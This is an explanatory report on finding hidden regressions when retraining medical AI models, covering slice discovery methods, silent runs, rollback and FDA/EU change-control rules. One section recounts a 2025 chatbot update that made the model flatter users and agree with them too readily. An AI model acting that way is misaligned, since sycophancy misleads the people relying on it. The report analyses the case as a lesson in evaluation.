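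Subbaswamy and colleagues tried AFISP on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. They used 60,998 hospital stays and 91 characteristics. The model's AUROC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5%. AFISP identified 13 weak groups. The weakest, 562 patients with both anaemia and nonspecific lung disease, had an AUROC of 0.81. Nine of the 13 groups were defined by two characteristics together, so reporting results by one characteristic at a time would have missed them. Retraining with more patients from the weakest group closed much of the gap and improved the overall AUROC.

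To find regressions instead of weak groups, a developer could run AFISP on the new head's loss minus the old head's loss for each patient.

### How often slice discovery finds true slices

Nobody has a complete list of the groups on which a real model fails, so researchers test a method by planting such groups and checking whether it finds them. Subbaswamy and colleagues created a dataset with ten yes-or-no features and scrambled the labels in a group defined by two of those features. They report that AFISP found the group 83.4% of the time, and that SliceFinder, a method that tries every combination of up to two features, found it 94.6% of the time. These percentages appear to be the midpoints of the published confidence intervals rather than the success rates, because the intervals match 43 and 49 successes in 50 trials, or 86% and 98%. On the hospital data, SliceFinder was less helpful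 because it returned 748 overlapping groups for an expert to review.

Error slices are harder to find in images. In its original 2022 tests, Domino found 36% of 1,235 planted slices, 12 points better than earlier methods. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compared four methods on 886 public test settings from the researchers behind Domino. The paper's own method, MCSD, ranked first on precision for slices caused by rare cases, wrong labels and spurious features. Domino usually came second, ahead of Spotlight and PlaneSpot.

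Precision at 10, the usual measure in these comparisons, is lenient. *CB-SLICE* (2026) defines it by taking the ten cases that best fit each discovered slice and calculating the share that belong to a given true slice. The true slice's score is the highest share among all the discovered slices. A method can therefore score 100% by finding ten members of a group of 200, and returning extra false slices can never lower its score. *CB-SLICE* partly addresses this by also measuring the share of the true slice that the matched slice contains.

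Measuring how many true slices a method finds is also difficult because one method may split a group that another leaves whole. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that the result then depends on the rule for matching discovered slices to true ones. It reports the precision and recall of the proposed descriptions as well as the usual measure. *HiBug2* (2025) found no standard way to evaluate these methods. It also found that fixing one slice improved results on others that overlapped with it, so several reported slices may share one cause.

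A hospital can therefore use slice discovery to suggest where a model may have regressed. If tests on fresh scans confirm a suggested slice, that is good evidence of a regression, but finding no slices is weak evidence that there isn't one.

### Groups the backbone does not separate

No clustering method can find a group that the embeddings don't separate from other cases. In the earlier example, the vendor's backbone gives free air and some bowel loops the same feature vector, (3, 1). If the old head flags both and the new head flags neither, every free air scan with that vector is a negative flip, and every bowel loop scan with it is a positive flip. If the bowel loop scans outnumber the free air scans, the cluster as a whole shows an improvement.

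A mixture of positive and negative flips in the same small region therefore suggests that the cases differ in a way that matters for the diagnosis but that the backbone does not capture. To find the difference, a developer can embed the same scans with another network or search the patient records. In the example with the high-risk clinic, AFISP could find the affected patients if the clinic were among the chosen characteristics.

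Even AFISP can't discover a problem in a group that is missing or rare in the test data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model that does very badly on patients with HIV.

### Running the new head silently

Live cases can include groups that are missing from the archive. In a silent run, also called shadow deployment, the new head makes a prediction for every incoming scan, but doctors see only the old head's answer. With a frozen backbone, this adds very little computation. ResNet-18 needs about 1.8 billion multiplications per image, and a second ten-class head adds 5,120.

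The length of the run should depend on the rarest finding that matters. If the hospital takes 100 scans a day and 1% show free air, it sees about one such scan a day. Collecting the 29 needed to detect a 10% loss reliably would take about a month.

A silent run can't show how doctors will respond to the new predictions. A staged release tests this by using the new head for a small share of patients first and increasing the share if nothing goes wrong. Assigning patients at random makes the comparison fair, whereas starting with one ward would mix the effect of the head with differences between wards. But if the first stage includes only 5% of patients, a scan showing free air will appear in that group only about once every 20 days. Staged release is therefore a poor way to look for losses on rare findings, and it should follow a silent run, not replace it.

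The hospital should also keep the old head running silently after the release. Otherwise it can no longer count negative flips on new patients.

### A regression that passed offline tests

In April 2025, a regression in GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, got through both offline tests and a trial with users. After an update, the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its offline evaluations had looked good and that a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It finished the release on April 25 and began a withdrawal on April 28 that took about a day.

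OpenAI had trained the model further with new reward signals, including one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, rather than retraining only its head. The case is still relevant to retrained heads. The trial measured user approval, which was a poor test for flattery because people often like being flattered. Overall accuracy can also be a poor test of a retrained head, because a regression can improve it too.

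### Monitoring when labels arrive late

After the release, it may take weeks to learn which predictions were wrong. The hospital may discover a missed perforation only when the patient returns for surgery. Doctors also tend to confirm severe cases sooner, so the first labels to arrive overrepresent them. The hospital can avoid this bias by comparing the heads only on scans old enough for nearly all the labels to have arrived.

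The new head can also influence the labels. A radiologist who sees the prediction "normal" may look less carefully and report the scan as normal, which makes a miss look like a correct answer. To check for this, the hospital can ask a second radiologist, who sees neither head's prediction, to read a sample of the scans where the heads disagree.

Some monitoring needs no labels. Subasri and colleagues, whose model predicts deaths within two weeks, used a statistical test to check whether the distribution of its outputs differed between recent and earlier patients. They repeated the test over a moving 14-day window. They found no shift over the pandemic period as a whole, but the moving window detected one in April 2020, during Ontario's first wave. The method also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two kinds of blood test. After these changes, the model did worse for several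 groups of patients, and its AUROC for respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. A switch to a more sensitive version of a third blood test caused no detectable shift.

An alarm of this kind shows that the patients or their tests have changed, but not whether the new head is worse than the old one. The share of scans on which the two heads disagree is more useful for judging that. If it was 4% during the silent run and rises to 8%, more patients are now of the kind on which the heads disagree, and somebody should label a sample of those cases. Retraining automatically after every alarm is risky because each new head can introduce its own regressions.

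### Rolling back

A hospital should decide before the release what would make it roll back to the old version, for example two confirmed cases of free air that the old head caught and the new one missed. Without a rule, people tend to explain away the first few cases, particularly if average performance still looks good.

Besides W and b, the hospital needs to keep the old head's thresholds and list of labels. It can practise switching back to the old head during the silent run and confirm that the old predictions return.

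Restoring the old head doesn't correct predictions that doctors have already used. If the hospital has saved the feature vectors, it can run the old head on every scan since the release, list the scans where the two heads' predictions differ, and ask radiologists to reread them. It should start with the scans where the old head predicted a dangerous finding and the new one didn't.

### Changing approved medical software

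In the United States, a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of approved medical software usually requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A manufacturer can instead describe planned changes in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) when it applies for authorization. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can later make those changes without applying again. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which replaced a December 2024 edition.

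A plan has three parts, which list the specific changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The changes can differ from site to site. The FDA's 2024 edition includes an invented example in which a manufacturer retrains software for ventilator settings to suit particular hospitals and a group of patients for whom it previously had too little data. A vendor could in principle propose a plan for retraining the head at each hospital, but the plan would cover only what the vendor does under its own quality system, not retraining that a hospital's staff decide to do.

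Several questions in the 2024 edition are directly relevant to hidden regressions. They cover which parts of the model will change and, if only some parts are retrained, how the manufacturer will make sure that other functions are not affected. They also cover which high-risk subgroups and challenging cases the manufacturer will test, and how it will check that a gain in one measure, such as sensitivity, doesn't cause an unacceptable loss in another. The manufacturer should also explain how it will detect changes in performance in patient subgroups after release, what it will do if it finds a new high-risk group, and whether it can roll back the update. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists similar points in its summary of the August 2025 edition, including subgroup monitoring and checks that performance doesn't get worse in areas the update wasn't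 meant to change.

The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent one. This prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed. For example, three updates that each lower sensitivity by two points would all pass a test that allows a three-point loss from the previous version, but together they would lower it by six points.

However, the guidance is not binding, and it sets no minimum performance for subgroups. Manufacturers propose their own groups and acceptance criteria, which the FDA reviews. The list of questions doesn't include one about the number of negative flips. The closest is whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data on the new version and tell people about clinically meaningful differences.

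*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses age, sex and a breathing test, so this was not a head-only change either. If any of this information is missing, the software uses version 1. The team, which includes employees of the manufacturer, tested both versions on the same 300 patients. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

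| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease, correctly flagged (of 83) | 34 | 37 |
| Patients without the disease, correctly not flagged (of 217) | 188 | 191 |
| All patients flagged | 63 | 63 |

The versions agreed on 96.7% of patients, so ten predictions changed. Correct answers rose by six, so eight of the changes must have been positive flips and two negative flips. The confidence intervals for the changes in sensitivity and specificity both extend below zero, which suggests one negative flip in each group. Version 2 therefore probably missed one patient with the disease whom version 1 had caught.

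Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report a p-value of 1.00 from McNemar's test. That fits a comparison of how many patients each version flagged, since five were newly flagged and five were no longer flagged. Testing the eight positive flips against the two negative flips would give about 0.11. Neither result is significant, but only the second compares accuracy. They also tested whether version 2 was worse by more than a preset limit of ten points, and ruled this out. For sensitivity, ten points is about eight of the 83 patients, so a fairly large regression could have passed.

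The subgroup results are too uncertain to rule out smaller regressions. Both versions found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose breathing was still good. The 300 patients were also in the study that supported version 1's authorization. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent bias when they reuse test data, because developers can gradually learn what scores well on a particular set.

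In the most recent full count, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found PCCPs in only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 (16.7%). In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about regulating devices that use generative AI. The paper is not guidance and does not commit the FDA to any approach. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that these devices can change when another company updates the underlying model. The options it describes for controlling changes range from internal records to prior FDA authorization, and PCCPs are one possible tool. The discussion paper also lists shadow deployment as one way to confirm that a device works in practice, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate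 Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The European Union is moving toward similar rules. Its AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, except for changes the provider defined in the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how detailed those definitions must be. A proposal from December 2025 would also add PCCPs to the EU's medical device rules. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) welcome this but point out that such plans cover only changes the manufacturer can anticipate. A manufacturer can easily anticipate retraining a head on local scans but can't easily predict which groups this will harm, so the plan has to include a way to look for them.
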